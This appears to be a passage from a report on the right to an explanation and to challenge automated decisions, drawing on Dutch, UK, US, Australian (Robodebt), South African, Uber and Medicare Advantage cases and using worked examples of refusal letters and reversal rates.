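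- the personal data that served as factors in the decision
- the essential elements of the algorithm, including the weight of each factor in this decision and intermediate results such as scores
- how the data relate to the outcome.

The organisation normally has a month to reply, and can take up to two more if the case is complex. The AP recommends giving a short overview first, with further detail for those who want it. It also cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear. In one of its examples of bad wording, a lender tells an applicant that they scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the improved version, the lender says that it rejected the application and that the amount requested had the most influence. This is much clearer, but the applicant would still need to know what amount would have been acceptable.

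The draft sorts models by how easily people can explain them. Small models, such as a formula that prices a house at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre, are the easiest to explain. Larger models in the middle of the range need extra techniques, such as SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals. The AP cites a study that found none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for a person to check it, so organisations may have to add their own information.

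The AP sees no technique that gives a sufficient explanation for opaque models. Before using such a model, an organisation must work out whether it can meet its duty to explain. The AP does not accept a language model's explanation of its own output. If a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, this justifies the answer but does not describe how the model produced it. A bank that let a language model decide on loans might therefore have no lawful way to explain its refusals.

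This may be too pessimistic, because a bank can rerun an application with a different income and report truthfully whether the outcome changes, even if nobody understands how the model works internally. The CJEU mentioned this kind of information. However, the Court also requires the organisation to explain how it used the data, which reruns can show only partly. The AP's position is stricter than anything the CJEU has said about language models, but it fits the experimental evidence on chain of thought.

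The draft is not binding. According to a notice for an AP workshop in May, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the guidance would appear later in 2026. No final version seems to be out yet.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally leave significant decisions to software if they tell people about the decision, let them respond, and give them a way to contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

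The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted on draft guidance from March to May 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) reports that the ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The difference might be small for Lind, because a Dutch bank could probably rely on the contract or consent exception. A British bank would not need to justify using software.

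Both CJEU rulings came after the UK left the EU, so British courts may take them into account but do not have to follow them. A British applicant therefore has a weaker basis for insisting on the level of detail that the CJEU required in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

### The United States

US law covers more credit refusals than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but requires less detail in the explanation. Lenders must normally notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If they refuse, they must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. This duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so a bank can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

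Stock phrases without figures satisfy the rule, so Lind's bank would probably have complied by ticking "length of residence" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The second reason might have made her suspicious, since she earns well above the bank's minimum. If a credit report contributed to a refusal, the applicant can also get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. This would not help Lind, because the bank itself misread her payslips.

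Further rules on automated decisions are due to take effect in Colorado, California and Connecticut from 2027. California's privacy regulations will let people ask a business how it used automated technology in a significant decision about them, including the logic and the outcome. They will also let people opt out of it in some cases, unless the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. But California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal financial privacy rules, so many borrowers may not benefit.

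Colorado's law, as first passed in 2024, was to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The right to correct the data would have helped Lind most. The state has since changed the law, which is partly why its rules have not yet taken effect.

### Two letters to Marta Lind

Under the European rules, the following letter would probably fail:

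> We assessed your application using an advanced model that considers income, debts, residential history and other factors. Low income and high debt may have affected your rating. The model belongs to our supplier and is confidential, so we cannot give further details.

Lind can't tell from the letter which income figure the bank used. The phrase "may have affected" leaves open whether the stated reasons were the real ones, and high debt barely mattered. Her short time at her address counted most, but the letter mentions residential history only as one of the factors the model uses. The bank also withholds information as secret without offering it to a regulator or court.

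A better letter, still based on the bank's original points system, might read:

> We refused your application for a $10,000 loan because our scoring system gave you 71 points and we refuse anyone with more than 60. More points mean a higher estimated risk that a borrower will not repay. Every applicant starts with 39 points. You received 18 more for having spent four months at your present address, 13 for an income of $2,000 a month, taken from one employer's payslips, and 1 for debt payments of $700 a month. We also require an income of at least $2,500 a month. With that income, you would have scored 58 and we would not have refused you. A longer stay at your address could have lowered your score to 53, but your recorded income would still have been too low. Having no debts would not have changed the result. A loan officer approved the refusal after seeing your score and a written summary,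 but not your payslips. If any of these figures is wrong, you can send us evidence, and a different officer, who can reverse the decision, will then review your whole file. You can also complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

Lind would see that the bank had missed her second job and that correcting this one figure should reverse the refusal. The sentence about her address shows why a "what if" statement has to account for every rule the bank applies. A longer stay at that address would have been enough to fix her score, so a letter based only on the score would have led her to wait for months when she only needed to send a payslip.

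The software firm might object that the points are a trade secret. If a regulator or court agreed, the bank could leave them out of the letter and keep the recorded data, the cut-off and the statement about a higher income, which would still let Lind find the mistake. Under the AP's draft, the bank would also have to tell her that it had limited the explanation, and why.

### What counts as meaningful human review

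A human reviewer's involvement before the decision can take the case outside Article 22. After the decision, the affected person can ask for a human to review it. In both cases, the law requires the reviewer to do more than sign off on the result.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), reviewers must consider all the relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) adds that the intervention must not be merely symbolic. The UK's 2025 Act similarly treats a decision as fully automated if no human is meaningfully involved. California's regulations give the most concrete test, which requires the reviewer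 to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

Lind's loan officer would fail the Californian test even with full authority to overturn the refusal, because the officer saw only the score and a paragraph and never analysed the payslips, the information that mattered. The Cigna doctors who signed off denials in bulk without opening patient records would fail for the same reason.

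Courts and regulators have started to ask for proof that humans are meaningfully involved in automated decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff's part in deactivating certain drivers' accounts was much more than symbolic. In November 2026 the AP reported that the Dutch tax authority could not demonstrate meaningful human intervention in its use of algorithms. The tax authority fell short on ten of the twelve points inspected, according to Metro's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). The finding on human intervention means that the tax authority had no adequate evidence that its staff review cases, not that nobody reviews them.

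Welingelichte Kringen's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* reports that the AP sampled Dutch debt collection agencies and concluded that some may well be making fully automated, and therefore prohibited, decisions without realising it. This could easily happen if, for instance, employees check the software's suggestions at first but gradually stop.

None of these legal tests depends on how many errors reviewers catch. A bank could give its officers training, authority and full files, and they might still accept most wrong advice, as participants did in several of the experiments described earlier. Results from tests with planted errors would be much better evidence than a written policy or an override rate. A bank whose officers caught 30 of 50 could at least show that they were really checking.

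### For and against individual explanation rights

The best argument for these rights is that the affected person often knows something nobody else in the process does. Lind knows she has two jobs, so she needs to see only one number to spot the error. An auditor would have to select her file and compare it with other records. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European consumer organisation, argues that people who cannot see how a company made a decision cannot detect errors or discrimination, or challenge an unfair outcome.

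Explanations have exposed discrimination too. The AP's draft describes a Finnish man whose loan application was automatically rejected. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. The case prompted a wider debate in Finland about credit scores. The AP also expects explanations to help organisations, because people who understand the factors behind a decision will file fewer hopeless objections.

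The main objection is that the rights depend on people who may not know about them. In an AP survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. People who do know may lack the time or confidence to ask for it, especially if they have just lost a benefit or a job. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) notes that scholars also doubt whether the rights can work in practice, because they are hard to enforce and a complex model's workings are hard to put into plain language.

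An individual explanation is also poorly suited to finding faults that affect whole groups. Lind's better letter shows how much her recent move counted against her, but not whether the penalty is justified or whom else it hurts. The Finnish case was unusual because the model used sex and language directly. If it had used something that correlates with them instead, the applicant would probably have learned nothing from his explanation, and only a comparison of many applicants would have exposed the pattern.

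Companies cite cost, trade secrets and the risk that applicants will game the system as reasons to limit explanations. The risk of gaming depends on which factor the explanation discloses. An applicant can't easily fake a higher income if the bank checks payslips, but can easily add a phrase that raises the score. The AP accepts a specific, demonstrable risk of manipulation as grounds for limiting an explanation, but not for withholding it altogether.

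A fluent explanation could discourage people from making a justified complaint. In several experiments, written reasons made reviewers more likely to accept wrong advice. Applicants might react the same way, though those experiments did not test this. The danger is greatest with general reasons such as "high debt", which sound sensible but give the reader nothing to check. It is much smaller when the letter includes the figures, because Lind can see that $2,000 is wrong without judging the bank's reasoning.

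These objections are stronger against relying on explanation rights alone than against having them. Several also point to possible improvements. BEUC wants companies to offer explanations without being asked, and wants the right to an explanation tied to the right to complain. Lind's bank could do the first cheaply by printing the income figure in every refusal letter.

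## Do challenges find and correct wrong decisions?

With a letter that gives the figures, Marta Lind could send the bank her second payslip and get the refusal reversed. That would fix her own case, but the software would still misread the files of other applicants with two jobs, many of whom would never complain. Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. A procedure needs at least six things to provide it:

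- notice, so that people know about the decision and how to challenge it
- specific reasons, such as "an income of $2,000 a month" and not just "low income"
- access to the data behind the decision, so that people can check it
- a reviewer who can consider new evidence and reverse the decision
- a deadline for the answer, because a benefit that arrives a year late doesn't pay this month's rent
- a route by which one reversal leads the organisation to find and correct similar cases.

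### Robodebt: hundreds of rulings that changed nothing

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits by the fortnight, and reduces them when the recipient earns money. A government scheme called Robodebt looked for people who had received too much. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and automatically issued a debt notice if the benefits then looked too high.

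Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The real rules are more complicated.) Sam Reid, a hypothetical recipient, earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. Reid then loses the job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full benefit.

| | Reid's real earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
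| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit received | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Supposed debt | $0 | $5,850 |

The reasoning error is inferring that someone who earned $26,000 in a year earned $1,000 every fortnight. The annual income and the arithmetic are both correct. Averaging works for someone with steady pay, but people often claim benefits for part of a year because their pay has stopped.

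According to The New Daily (2023), the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about A$2,000 each. Several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body, and many of them won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, issued the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. The tribunal rejected averaging in at least 424 cases, according to a minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The minister was a political opponent of the government that ran the scheme, but attributed the figure to the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. A total of 424 rulings is only about one for every 900 people who wrongly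 lost money.

The department running the scheme neither changed its method nor appealed to the tribunal's higher tier. The Canberra Times quotes the inquiry's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". An appeal would have made the cases public. Without one, other people with averaged debts had little chance of learning that anyone had already won.

The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read a key ruling. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, though many of the staff presumably had other work. Nobody had to read them all, because a clerk who noted why the department lost each case would have recorded the same reason hundreds of times.

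Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that oversight agencies also held several inquiries without ending the scheme. Litigation was needed to end it. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the government abandoned averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's first decision. That month, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government also consented to a Federal Court order that averaged income alone cannot establish a debt. A public court order about the method was much harder for the government to ignore than a private tribunal ruling, which it could treat as one person's win.

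A class action then extended the result to other people. Under a 2021 settlement, the government agreed to pay A$112 million and to stop recovering invalid debts from certain group members, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation (The New Daily, 2026). But group members had to register by 6 March 2026 to claim compensation, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

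The Royal Commission made several recommendations to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions. The Australian Government has accepted all the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The equivalent for Lind's bank would be to record the cause of every reversal and search its other files for the same fault.

### South Africa: an appeal that repeats the check

Robodebt's tribunal could overturn a debt when it saw better evidence, but the rules for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant barred any new evidence from appeals. The grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults with incomes of R624 a month or less. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) automatically checks applicants against bank records and government databases.

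In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Twala found serious faults in both checks. The bank check treated every deposit as income, whatever the money was for. The database check used outdated records, so a person could still be listed under student aid or unemployment insurance that no longer applied to them.

Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from a neighbour who has asked her to buy groceries for him. Her deposits now exceed R624, so SASSA refuses her the grant. She can appeal online within 90 days, but she can't submit anything that SASSA did not have when she applied, such as a note from the neighbour. The appeal tribunal therefore refuses her too, because it sees the same R700 without the explanation.

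The government conceded in court that this appeal process was too narrow. In January 2025 Twala ruled against the online-only application, both automated checks and the ban on new evidence. To lift the ban, he deleted the word "not" from a rule that said appellants "may not submit any evidence".

The government appealed. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. According to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*, the Department of Social Development later told a parliamentary committee that it was still waiting for the ruling.

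Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the applicants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, said at the hearing that people lodge a million appeals a month and 99% of them fail. Even if the figure is right, it is very weak evidence that the refusals were correct, because an appeal that relies on the same records will repeat any mistakes in them.

Nobody seems to have a firm figure for the errors. Brickhill said that faulty databases may wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants. The applicants in the High Court case had cited a 2021 report suggesting that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. The report inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often people move in and out of work. The 35% is a share of eligible people, and the share of refusals that were wrong could be much higher or lower.

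The fall in the number of recipients is a poor measure of error too. The legal scholar Gaffley attributes the drop, from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022, to the updated digital application process. But the same rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, and many people lost the grant because they no longer qualified.

The government's best argument rests on the number of cases. Its lawyer, Herman van Eeden, told the appeal court that the system handles about 15 million people and that replacing automation with human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated records can wrongly exclude people, but said they could correct their information and appeal. Twala had already called it absurd to make applicants responsible for updating the government's own databases.

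Van Eeden's argument is stronger for applications than for appeals. SASSA would need about 1,000 full-time reviewers to spend ten minutes on each of a million appeals a month. That is a lot of staff, but not impossible for a grant with about 8 million recipients. Correcting a faulty record once could also spare an applicant from appealing again the next month.

### Uber: six years from complaint to fine

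Following a complaint, the Dutch regulator, the AP, fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for its automated treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings. Software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some accounts when ratings stayed low. The AP found that no human took part in these decisions and that Uber did not tell drivers enough about them.

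The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority took over because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam. The complaint had already led to fines over other matters, with €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for transferring data outside the EU.

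Uber calls the decision wrong and the fine disproportionate. It told Sterling (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that drivers can dispute a suspension. It also said that few people were affected, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

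The count of 126 drivers covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out drivers whom Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of the 126, which sounds excessive, but the AP based it on Uber's worldwide size, as a fraction of the company's 2025 turnover.

The AP's findings concern how Uber made these decisions, not how many were wrong. For example, if Uber's software suspended a driver for taking an unnecessary detour, the driver might have been overcharging the passenger or avoiding a closed road. Without a human check, the software's mistakes are more likely to go uncorrected, but only a review of individual cases could show how often it made them.

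The complaint helped drivers who had not complained, because Uber has stopped the violations. The Swiss group PersonalData.io had helped French drivers seek data about the decisions affecting their work, which eventually led to the investigation. The fine does not compensate the drivers, so the group is preparing a class action to seek compensation. Uber has appealed the fine, and the courts have not yet given a final ruling.

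### Medicare Advantage: few appeals, mostly successful

Almost every appeal in South Africa reportedly fails, but most succeed in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities. Patients often need the insurer's approval before a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the US health policy organisation KFF, gives the latest figures.

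| Stage, 2024 | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Refused in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| Appealed | About 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Reversed in full or in part | About 380,000 | 80.7% |

The last two numbers are calculated from KFF's percentages. About 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged. Some of the patients may have paid for the treatment themselves or gone without it, and others may have agreed with the insurer.

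These figures do not show how well algorithms perform. Insurers report totals to the government without saying which refusals involved software, so the 80.7% combines any refusals that an algorithm suggested with those that people decided on their own. KFF also notes that some reversals may be due to missing paperwork. If a doctor's office forgets to attach a scan and later sends it with the appeal, both the refusal and the reversal may have been correct.

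In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in 2023, the plaintiffs allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to cut off nursing care that doctors considered necessary. They say the program has a 90% error rate, based on how often refusals were reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge let claims about breach of contract proceed and dismissed others. The ruling did not decide whether the program had caused wrongful refusals or how often.

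### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The 90% figure would be an error rate only if the refusals that people appealed were typical of all refusals. They probably aren't, because people are more likely to appeal when they have good evidence, a helpful doctor or a lot to lose.

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests. Patients appeal 100 of the refusals and the insurer reverses 80. An auditor then rechecks a random 90 of the 900 unappealed refusals and finds that 9 were wrong. This 10% error rate suggests that about 90 of the 900 were wrong.

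| | Appealed | Not appealed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Wrong | 80 | About 90 | About 170 |
| Share wrong | 80% | 10% | 17% |

The reversal rate is 80%, but the error rate is about 17%. Appeals corrected 80 of an estimated 170 errors, slightly less than half. The estimate for the other 90, all among unappealed refusals, is rough because finding 9 errors in a sample of 90 is consistent with a total of about 50 to 160. The overall error rate could therefore be between 13% and 24%.

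This calculation assumes that the insurer decided every appeal correctly and that each reversal corrected an error in the original decision. But some of the 20 failed appeals may have deserved to succeed, as the South African case suggests, and a reversal may rest on new evidence. Lind's bank already had the payslips from both of her jobs, so its refusal was a mistake. If she had sent payslips from only one job, the refusal would have been correct on the evidence the bank had, and reversing it later would not show a fault in the software.

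KFF's figures leave the rate of wrong refusals in Medicare Advantage very uncertain. Successful appeals reversed about 9% of all refusals. If each reversal corrected an error and every other refusal was right, the error rate would be about 9%. If the unappealed refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it would be 81%. Only a check of unappealed cases could narrow that range.

Comparing insurers by their reversal rates has the same problem. Centene reversed 95.5% of the refusals that patients appealed, and Kaiser Foundation Health Plan reversed 51.0%. But patients appealed only 1.6% of Kaiser's refusals, so its reversal rate is weak evidence about the rest. A high reversal rate could mean that an insurer makes many mistakes, that it corrects them readily, or that only patients with very strong cases appeal.

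A reversal rate can even fall when a procedure improves. Suppose the insurer in the example starts sending clearer letters, and 250 patients appeal instead of 100. The insurer reverses 120 refusals, so the reversal rate drops from 80% to 48%. But appeals now correct about 71% of the errors, up from 47%. An insurer could keep its reversal rate high by making appeals harder.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

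Clearer letters might also lead to fewer appeals. In an experiment by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from an AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about the study, gives average answers on a seven-point scale.

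| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

Both kinds of explanation raised trust and made people less inclined to appeal. The researchers attribute much of the increase in trust to a feeling that the court was treating people with respect. The press release's title slightly overstates the findings. A score of 4 is the midpoint of the scale, so people given an explanation were close to neutral about the AI's reliability, and they still leaned towards appealing. The case was also imaginary, and someone who has really lost a home or a benefit might behave differently.

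Fewer appeals are good if the decisions are right, because people avoid the cost and worry of a hopeless case and reviewers have more time for the others. If the decisions are wrong, fewer appeals leave more mistakes in place. The press release reports no comparison between right and wrong decisions, so we can't tell from the results whether explanations mainly deterred people who would have lost.

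Suppose 170 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, as in the insurer's case, and half of the refused applicants would appeal if they were given no explanation. A vague but reassuring explanation might cut this to 40%, whether or not the refusal was right. If the explanation listed the data behind the decision, applicants could check it, and perhaps 70% of those wrongly refused would appeal, but only 20% of the others.

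| Explanation | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Rightly refused people who appeal | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 415 | 500 |
| Reassuring | 68 | 332 | 400 |
| Checkable | 119 | 166 | 285 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why an organisation shouldn't judge its letters by the number of appeals. Both explanations reduce that number, but the reassuring one leaves 17 more wrongly refused people without a correction, while with the checkable one, 34 more of them appeal. Lind's bank could test its letters by giving volunteers fictional refusals, some with a planted error such as a missing income, and comparing how often they would appeal the sound and faulty refusals.
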